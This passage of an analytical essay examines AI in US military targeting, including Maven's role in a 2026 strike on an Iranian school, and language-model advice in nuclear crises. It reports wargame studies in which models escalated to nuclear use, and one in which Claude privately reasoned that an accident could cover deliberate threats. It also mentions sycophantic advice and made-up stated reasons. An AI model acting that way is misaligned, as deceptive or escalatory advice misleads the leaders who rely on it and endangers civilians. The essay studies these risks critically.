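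Most public information about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. They said the military's main intelligence database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a software tool that was not linked to that database. Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it appeared among the targets recommended for the first day.

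Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that the site then went through the usual review by analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence and saw no sign that Maven was to blame.

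On the officials' account, people, not AI, had mistaken a school for a base years earlier. If staff checked less because they thought Maven would warn them, they made something like an omission error, except that the system apparently had no such warning. The captain of the USS Sides made a similar mistake in 1988 when he deferred to an assessment he only imagined the Aegis system had made.

Maven may also have contributed by letting planners rush. Staff used it to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. But the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and planners might have rushed the lists even without Maven. The published accounts do not show how high Maven ranked the school, whether its users could see how old the intelligence was, or whether the strike would have gone ahead without the software.

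Many outlets have reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but most are repeating Bloomberg, so they add little independent evidence. The officials may have an interest in sharing the blame with software, and Palantir has an interest in denying that software contributed. The Pentagon's full report could resolve some of this uncertainty. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that defence officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

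### How volume changes review

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them all in under six hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 person-hours, which requires 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At the faster pace, a reviewer who spends an extra ten minutes on one doubtful target uses the time needed to review 30 others, so careful reviewers can appear slow.

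A large force could often sustain the slower pace. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, and 22 people each working an eight-hour shift could have spent half an hour on every target. That would be enough time to compare a recent satellite image with the database entry, though not to investigate fully. The time spent on each target therefore depends partly on how many people a force assigns to review them.

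The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who might have done this work. Its civilian harm mitigation teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to strike that are less dangerous to them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, the Los Angeles Times reports. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of planning.

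Berliner Zeitung says staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets within a few days. At half an hour per target, one person working eight-hour days would need more than two months to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need just over six days. Even the old team might therefore not have reached every target. The team could have started with sites next to houses and schools, but the officials could not say whether it would have spotted the mistake at Minab.

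### When an approval is a judgement

A hurried approval lacks what campaigners and diplomats call "meaningful human control". Roughly, this means that a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough power over it, for the decision to be theirs. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons, and governments have never agreed on a definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter one, which requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons, such as the presence of children. It also requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

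An approval counts as a judgement only if the officer has time to look for evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and can get that evidence from somewhere other than the recommendation. Suppose six reviewers each catch half of all mistakes. If they work from separate evidence, only one mistake in 64 gets past all of them. If they all read the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and up to half could get through. The reviewers at Minab seem to have been closer to the second situation, so the number of people in the chain is weak evidence of how well they checked the target.

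The officer must also be free to refuse without harming his or her career. An army that formally grants this authority can still undermine it by setting a quota. The Israeli analyst quoted earlier said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated, a practice that would penalize doubt even if nobody had forbidden it.

The share of AI-recommended targets that officers refuse is a rough test of how well they check them. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and officers refuse one in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of the mistakes. A higher refusal rate would not prove that they were judging well, because they might be refusing sound targets. Planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise would show whether officers refuse the wrong ones.

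An officer who approves an AI-generated target may feel that the machine shares the blame, which is called moral buffering. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned in the 2000s that the displays people use to control weapons could act as a "moral buffer" that lets them distance themselves from the harm they do. Moral buffering differs from automation bias because the officer need not think the machine is right. He may doubt a target and approve it anyway because he feels the fault would not be his alone.

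There is little evidence for moral buffering in targeting. Skitka's students made more errors if they felt that a computer aid relieved them of responsibility, but they were watching gauges, not approving strikes. Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving two groups of officers the same recommendations. They would tell one group that each officer would answer personally for mistakes, and the other that the software's developer would share responsibility. If the second group approved more doubtful strikes but rated the targets as equally likely to be genuine, moral buffering would be the best explanation.

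Organisations can also pass responsibility to each other. After Minab, Palantir said that checking the data was not its job, while some staff who used its software had apparently thought it was. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI. This would make it harder to blame the machine, but it would be unfair to an officer who had 20 seconds to decide and no other evidence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

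### What the rules cover

The law of war applies whatever software an officer uses. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target at Minab. But the law does not specify how long verification must take or which sources are enough.

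The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. If Maven recommends a building as a target and a crew fires a missile at it, the directive sets no rules for checking the recommendation.

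Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that operators must carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage and keep records of the system's reasoning. The directive would still need to define "carefully", since an officer could claim that a 20-second review was careful. The records would help investigators only if they contained the system's real reasons, and the reasons a language model gives are sometimes made up.

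The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and sets no minimum standard for reviewing a target.

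Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The talks focus on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so systems that only recommend targets are largely outside their scope. Decisions are made by consensus, so a single state can block a stronger text.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

AI could make strikes less harmful to civilians by distinguishing them better from soldiers, comparing more ways of striking a target and noticing contradictions that tired analysts miss. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some inconsistencies. If it works, it would do what some Centcom staff had wrongly believed Maven already did. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes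 a Centcom spokesman as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". The time it saves could be used for checking.

Commanders can also use that time for more strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that identifies 100 targets a year as lawful and an AI system that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The AI could lead to more mistaken strikes even if it is more accurate. If the human process misidentifies 10 per cent of its targets and the AI misidentifies 1 per cent, a force that attacks every target would hit 10 wrong targets a year with the human process and about 180 with the AI, or 18 times as many.

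Strikes on correctly identified targets also add to the harm, because they can lawfully kill bystanders. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. AI eases that limit. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that a state in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without AI.

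Evidence from past campaigns does not settle whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm. Shabibi examined early use of Maven in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that before the war with Iran, the administration had let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force, widened the categories of target and ended the military's programme for reducing civilian harm, so the same difficulty arises there.

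Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter limits for strikes that AI helps to plan. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow it only against high-value targets. These limits would restore some of the restraint that limited capacity used to impose, but they could also encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

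None of these limits would show a commander whether hitting more targets helps to win the war. An officer can judge every target on a list correctly even if no one has considered whether the list should be so long. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes help to win, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

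## AI advice in international crises and nuclear decisions

AI could influence which targets officers approve, and also whether a head of government goes to war, widens a war or uses nuclear weapons. Critics mainly fear unintended escalation, in which a government intensifies or expands a conflict more than it meant to, or responds to an attack that isn't happening.

The argument that AI advice makes this more likely has four premises:

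1. The advice sometimes wrongly favours escalation, or contains some other error that leads to it.
2. Leaders or their staffs give the advice enough weight to change a decision.
3. They have too little time to catch the error.
4. The usual checks, such as a second sensor, a dissenting adviser or a call to the other side, also fail.

AI advice causes an unintended escalation only if several things go wrong in the same crisis. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice in one crisis in five, leaders follow that advice one time in four, and nobody catches the error in half of those cases. AI advice would then cause an unintended escalation in one crisis in 40. But if it also prevented one in every 20 crises from escalating by mistake, it would make unintended escalation less likely overall. Showing that AI advice increases the risk therefore requires a comparison with what leaders would do without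 AI, as well as evidence that AI can fail.

### Do the models lean towards escalation?

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight simulated countries for 14 days. All five models they tested showed some form of escalation, even when the game began peacefully, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Those models are now out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

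In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

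Deadlines seemed to increase escalation greatly. On Payne's scale, tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest move in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A model that escalates little in one test may therefore escalate much further in another. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

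The games may overstate how readily these models would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a player about to lose at the deadline had little to gain from restraint. Payne did not have people play the same game, so it is unclear whether people would have been more careful.

It is also unclear why the models escalate. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games with many turns produce patterns too complex for researchers to isolate the causes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and they also say that nobody knows the cause.

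Users can reduce the tendency without knowing its cause. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful-start version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, or added a short passage to its instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
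|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that the tendency to escalate can be changed. However, they tested only one model, and countries still escalated somewhat in every setting. The de-escalation instruction eliminated nuclear attacks, but the reported average implies that there were only about six in the ten unmodified games.

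A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice, either. The researchers did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, and a model that always recommended giving way would score very well. Instructions can also backfire. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China and gave models the president's three priorities, of which the first was protecting American service members and the last was avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them.

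Advice can also lead to escalation when it isn't extreme. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An AI adviser that made this mistake could encourage a president to push a rival too far.

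### Would leaders follow the advice?

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon later misfires and causes casualties among the militia. The experts worked in 48 teams to recommend actions to the president, and the models simulated similar teams.

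The models and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where they differed, the models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

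This comparison would help a government that was thinking of replacing its experts with a model. It does not show what experts would do after reading a model's recommendation. Payne's games don't show this either, because the models in them play leaders rather than advise them.

The researchers told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, but this made no detectable difference to what the teams recommended. If experts also ignored what they knew about an AI adviser's accuracy, they would follow a bad adviser as readily as a good one. But experts may treat an adviser differently from a weapon, and with 48 teams the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

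Other experiments have put the AI on the opposing side. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés played through about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis against an AI that imitated Russia. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. Kahn and colleagues studied cadets taking AI advice, but the task was identifying aircraft. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals forecasting political events gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms.

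No published experiment seems to have given AI advice to randomly chosen crisis teams and measured whether it changed their decisions. Researchers could do this with Lamparth's scenario by dividing teams into five groups. Two groups would read a memo recommending a strike, and two would read an equally well-argued memo recommending restraint. In each pair, one group would be told that an AI wrote the memo and the other that a human analyst did. The fifth group would get no memo. With 48 teams, each group would have only nine or ten, so researchers would need many more teams to detect anything but a large effect.

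Leaders may also follow AI advice without knowing it. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the US military's European headquarters who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the president then reads a memo with three options, he may not know a model proposed them, so any distrust he has of AI would not protect him. A sycophantic model might also have favoured the option the officer hinted he preferred.

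### Time and checks

According to Payne, meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 produced 43 hours of recordings. A warning of incoming missiles may leave a leader only minutes. So the premise that time is short is plausible for nuclear warning but weak for most of a slow crisis, unless one side sets an ultimatum. Even in a slow crisis, extra time may not help advisers check a claim that the rival is bluffing, since they may not find out until the rival acts.

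The usual checks may fail, as they seem to have done at Minab, if three agencies consult the same model about the same reports and agree only because they share an error. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) lists groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree, among the things AI could affect. Threat can also make a group less open to new information.

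A staff might try to restore disagreement by asking a model to simulate a debate, but this did not work well with the models that Lamparth and colleagues tested. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss the problem until they reached agreement, and longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Newer models may argue better, but all sides of the argument would still come from one system.

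Yee-Kuang Heng looks to education, procedures for challenging assumptions, and institutions such as intelligence-sharing partnerships as checks. The partnerships seem most useful when an ally has its own sensors and analysts, because an ally that only reads the same AI assessment adds little.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false warning. Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning.

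The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. But Petrov said in interviews years later that he had expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar detected no missiles, although this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radar's horizon.

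The satellites detected what looked like five launches, and Petrov also considered whether so few made sense as a war plan. Engineers could build the same expectation, that a real attack would involve more missiles, into a modern AI. That expectation could have been wrong, because a government trying to kill the Soviet leaders before they could respond might have started with a few missiles.

A more reliable warning system would have made a false alarm harder to doubt. Suppose a five-missile attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting during any watch, and the system would certainly detect it. If the system also raises a false alarm in one watch in 1,000, only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If engineers reduce false alarms to one watch in 100,000, about half are real. An officer should take the second system's alarms much more seriously, but this also gives him less reason to doubt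 a false one.

The better system could still be safer, as with the improved classifier described earlier. Even if officers passed on all of its false alarms as real attacks, it would do worse than the old system only if they had been passing on fewer than 1 per cent of the old system's false alarms. But this calculation assumes that engineers know the false-alarm rate. They can test for the clouds they have thought of, but not for every unusual reflection or trick an enemy might try.

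Even a 50 per cent chance of attack would not justify launching missiles in response. Under the threshold introduced earlier, *B* is now the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *A* is the additional loss from failing to launch during a real attack. *B* is enormous, while *A* may be much smaller because launching would not save the cities already under attack, and smaller still if the country could retaliate later. The threshold could therefore be well above 90 per cent. A leader who thinks the attack would destroy all the country's missiles may put *A* higher and accept weaker evidence.

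### When the rival also uses AI

Sunlight caused the false alarm that Petrov faced, but an enemy may create misleading evidence on purpose. A country planning an invasion could move its troops as it had in earlier exercises, so that the defender's AI predicts another exercise. If the defender uses a publicly available model, the invader can get the same model and test the deception on it until it works. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could fake evidence that one was attacking the other.

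AI also makes intentions harder to read, because an alarming move might be a machine's mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident. Some players then considered exploiting the confusion. In one game, Claude reasoned privately that an accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

A government that blames its AI for an alarming move may be telling the truth or making an excuse. Suppose 30 of 100 alarming moves are machine errors, and governments always admit these. If they also claim error after half of the 70 deliberate moves, rivals will hear 65 claims, of which 30 are true. A claim of error then raises the chance that the move was a mistake from 30 to 46 per cent, which may not be enough to persuade a frightened rival to wait. The government could make its claim more convincing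 by doing something that would spoil a planned attack, such as withdrawing the ships involved.

Knowing that their own side caused an accident does not always make people back down. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, expert teams that had been aggressive before the AI weapon misfired had an estimated 94 per cent chance of taking aggressive action afterwards, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen de-escalation.

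Governments also feel pressure to match a rival's speed. If one government thinks another can use AI to decide on an attack in ten minutes, it may give its own leaders less time to think. Both would be safer if both took longer, but neither wants to be the slower one. This pressure is strongest when striking first could destroy the other side's weapons, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to decide immediately.

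Many nuclear powers rely on submarines to preserve their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because submarines are hard to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss what would happen if AI made them easy to find. Leaders who feared losing their submarines might feel they had to act faster, even if they never took advice from AI.

### How AI could prevent escalation

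AI advice could also give leaders more time. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, said AI could automate data collection and speed up data sharing with allies, according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). If a leader has ten minutes after a missile warning and AI cuts the time needed to process sensor data from four minutes to one, the leader has nine minutes to think instead of six. But the benefit disappears if the government responds by demanding a decision three minutes sooner.

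Planners can also use AI to test their assumptions before a crisis. They could simulate a blockade thousands of times and look for ways it might lead to nuclear war. Finding even one plausible path that nobody on the staff had considered would be useful, whether or not they trusted the model's estimate of how often a blockade ends in nuclear war.

Predicting a particular opponent is harder. Lamparth and colleagues described all the simulated players on a team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", but this did not significantly change the models' choices. Payne's newer models seemed better at predicting one another. Without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. But under deadlines, the models sometimes failed to predict that a previously restrained opponent would escalate sharply, which is the kind of change a leader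 most needs to anticipate.

AI could help correct misperceptions by pointing out how a move looks to the other side. In one of Payne's games, Claude flagged that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway. A president advised by Claude in the second game could have used its warning and rejected its recommendation. This is a reason to ask AI for assessments before recommendations. The displays that Navy designers built after the Vincennes disaster mostly followed this approach.

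Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes people more important in war. As statistical prediction becomes easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable because predictions are of little use without them. For example, a government that cannot tell a rival's military exercises from preparations for war might respond to both with the same routine alert. If AI could tell them apart, leaders would have to decide how to respond to each and which risks to accept.

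The argument shows why judgement would be more valuable, but leaders might not exercise it. They might adopt the recommendation that came with the prediction, since language models readily offer both. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that good data and clear judgement may be lacking in war. Nuclear crises are an extreme case, because they are rare and no great power has used nuclear weapons against another that also had them. A model can learn what an aircraft looks like from many examples, but it has very few examples of how a nuclear-armed leader behaves when facing defeat.

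### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint document on human control of nuclear weapons during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks reported. Russia was not part of either statement.

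Broader agreement has been harder to reach. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025, which called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. The outlet, which is not a strong source, also cites the South China Morning Post as saying that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control around their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

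At their summit, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). None of the pledges listed in Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* concerns AI. At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep all weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

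A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions does not cover the AI advice that informs them. A president who ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision personally. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's 2024 commitment to human control a valuable first step. They also say that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations less priority than AI for planning and intelligence analysis. But planning and intelligence could shape a nuclear decision long before anyone considers a launch.

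*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch and test whether each combination of AI and other systems stays below it. The limit would cover launches caused by bad advice as well as automatic launches, but the probability would be very hard to establish. About 80 years have passed without an accidental launch. Even if the risk had stayed constant, that record would rule out only yearly risks above roughly 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Engineers would have to estimate smaller risks by testing the parts of the system, and they would underestimate the risk if they missed a single fault that could cause errors in several parts at once.
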